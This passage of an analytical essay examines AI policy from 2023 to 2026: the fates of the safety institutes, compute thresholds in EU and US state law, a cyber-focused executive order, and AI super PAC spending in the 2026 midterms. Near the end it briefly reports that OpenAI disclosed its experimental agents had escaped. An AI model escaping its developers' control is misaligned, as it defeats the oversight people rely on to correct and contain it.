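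Both institutes date from November 2023, and people from the safety network worked at each. Their different fates suggest that trained staff were necessary but far from sufficient, since the fellowships that train them can't make a president appoint a director. Britain had a lasting reason to support its institute. It builds few of the most advanced models itself, and an institute that companies trust gives it early access to them. Sunak had wanted much the same access in 2023.

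### Where the people went

Most of the early specialists stayed in the field, as the groundwork account predicts. Jade Leung, who wrote about export controls with Allan Dafoe in 2019, became the British institute's chief technology officer and then Keir Starmer's adviser on AI. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Tarun Chhabra, who had run technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, joined Anthropic, and so did Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute.

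The moves to Anthropic support the capture account more. People who learned about AI policy on a donor's or a government's money now use that knowledge for a company with a large stake in the rules. But they needed new jobs after the 2024 election, and a Republican White House was unlikely to hire them. Their jobs in 2025 are also poor evidence of what they wanted in 2022.

Sunak's case is the best documented. In 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former British ministers must consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking such jobs. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) calls him "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and accepts that some of his policies could have benefited a company like Anthropic. But he had never met the company alone as prime minister, and his one recorded meeting with Dario Amodei was the Downing Street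 discussion of May 2023, which other executives also attended. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office.

The committee relied largely on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it, and looked for decisions that favoured Anthropic in particular. A summit that raised the standing of every leading AI company would not count as one. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. He also agreed not to lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise it on British government contracts for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026.

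### The thresholds that became law

The compute threshold outlived the American order that first used it. By late 2026 it was part of one European and two American state laws:

| Measure | Which models or companies it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
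| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's, after amendments | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Trump's Executive Order 14409 | Models that reach a secret level of hacking ability | Signed in June 2026; voluntary |

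The state laws use the threshold that Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in July 2023. Training runs have grown so fast since then that the leading companies' newest models almost certainly exceed it. The threshold made little practical difference in the order, but California now uses it to determine who must publish a safety plan.

These laws are good evidence for the groundwork account, because the idea survived the loss of its first sponsor. The ChatGPT account explains them less easily, because California and New York acted in the second half of 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release and before the security incidents of 2026. But interest in AI had never fallen very far, so there was no quiet period in which to test this account properly.

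Washington meanwhile chose a threshold based on ability rather than compute. Under Executive Order 14409, security agencies test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government asks developers of the strongest models to give it access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. A test of ability can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. But nobody can run such a test until the model exists, and outsiders cannot check this one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

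The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from safety, such as giving AI systems human values, to security, such as protecting them from attack. Under the order, the Treasury leads, with the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. NIST, which houses the former safety institute, now called CAISI, is only one of the agencies they must consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new tests might still build on CAISI's existing tests, which began under Biden.

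Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives, and signed the narrower version twelve days later. If those reports are right, the president listened to the safety network's opponents, and the episode is a better example of corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, than anything the network did that year.

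### From fellowships to elections

The safety network of 2023 worked mostly through research, advice and paid fellows. By 2026 its allies were openly trying to elect candidates. Much of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but many also take money from nonprofits that do not have to name theirs.

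Leading the Future, the industry's political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, much of it from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Public First, a rival network formed later, wanted stronger safeguards and got much of its money from Anthropic.

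Some donors say they were responding to this. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026) that he feared a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry's money made candidates afraid to oppose it. Curi's article, *AI safety money floods into political races*, also names donors who worked at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee.

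The clearest breakdown of the spending comes from Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups competing over AI policy. It uses federal filings up to 6 November and counts $72.3 million:

| Faction | Main groups and donors | Spending | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Leading the Future: investors and Brockman | $27.9 million | Lost all three of its competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
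| AI Safety | Public First: Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | $44.4 million, together with the AI Populists | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| AI Populists | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together: technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Included above | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker collects the filings automatically, so the sums are easy to check, but it sorts every group as either "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". Gage points out that these labels hide differences within each group. The AI Populists care more about who controls AI than about whether it might escape control, so the $44.4 million does not measure spending by people worried about catastrophe. The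 filings also leave out state elections, which both sides have spent money on, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

Other counts differ in what they include. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a rival tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. That figure measures donations, which groups can save for later, and it counts Anthropic as part of the industry. Whether to count Anthropic's money with the safety network or with the companies is another form of the old dispute about capture.

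Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Yet *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period. Both can be true, because a large gift for other work lets a nonprofit spend its other donations on candidates.

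The two main networks spent more than two-fifths of their combined primary money on one Democratic race in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, described the race as part of a proxy war over federal regulation. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for either network.

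The general election is no easier to interpret. The populists' perfect record on eleven targets covers ten people, because both of their groups opposed Senator Jon Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The ads often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that groups with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC ran ads that never mentioned AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 video campaigns, which described one candidate as having "fought back against MAGA" and another as a "MAGA warrior".

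Campaign money can also have an effect without winning a race. A candidate who sees what happened to Bores may decide to say nothing about AI, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. This kind of influence is as hard to trace as a Senate fellow's advice. But it is easier to see who is paying, and critics who wanted Horizon to disclose its donors should count that as some improvement.

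### Why concern returned in 2026

The federal government started to act again before that summer's public alarm. Trump signed the June order seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped. The most likely reason is that AI models had become much better at hacking, the ability agencies must measure under the order. His administration had revoked Biden's order and renamed his institute, and it had no wish to please effective altruists, whom it soon attacked by name. Its return to testing models before release therefore strongly supports the central claim of the ChatGPT account, that changes in the technology can move governments without much help from advocates. The network can still take some credit for the method, since the government had been running such tests since Biden's presidency.

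The incidents and the warnings came close together. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, and a letter from AI company employees followed within the week. In mid-September, several company leaders called for slower development. Scribner reported that on 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over". That month, Trump also asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

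In a Politico poll published after all of this, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Because of that timing, the poll cannot separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the warnings. It also cannot show how much fear had grown since 2023, because the poll that Scott Alexander cited that year was about whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, and people can support that even if they think the risk is small.

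The warnings were not fully independent of the network. Forlini notes that many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies, and some of the employees who pressed their bosses in 2026 had probably taken their jobs because of the movement. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The groundwork account describes this kind of influence, though here it worked more through companies than through government. But the network did not cause OpenAI's agents to escape, and the warnings would have been much easier to dismiss without such incidents.

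In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, though they write for the Center for AI Safety, which had every reason to welcome the 56 percent figure.

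The question also put AI and data centres together. Voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win Congress. People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any opinion about human extinction. None of the three accounts of 2023 predicted that the most effective opposition to the AI industry would come from people living near its data centres.
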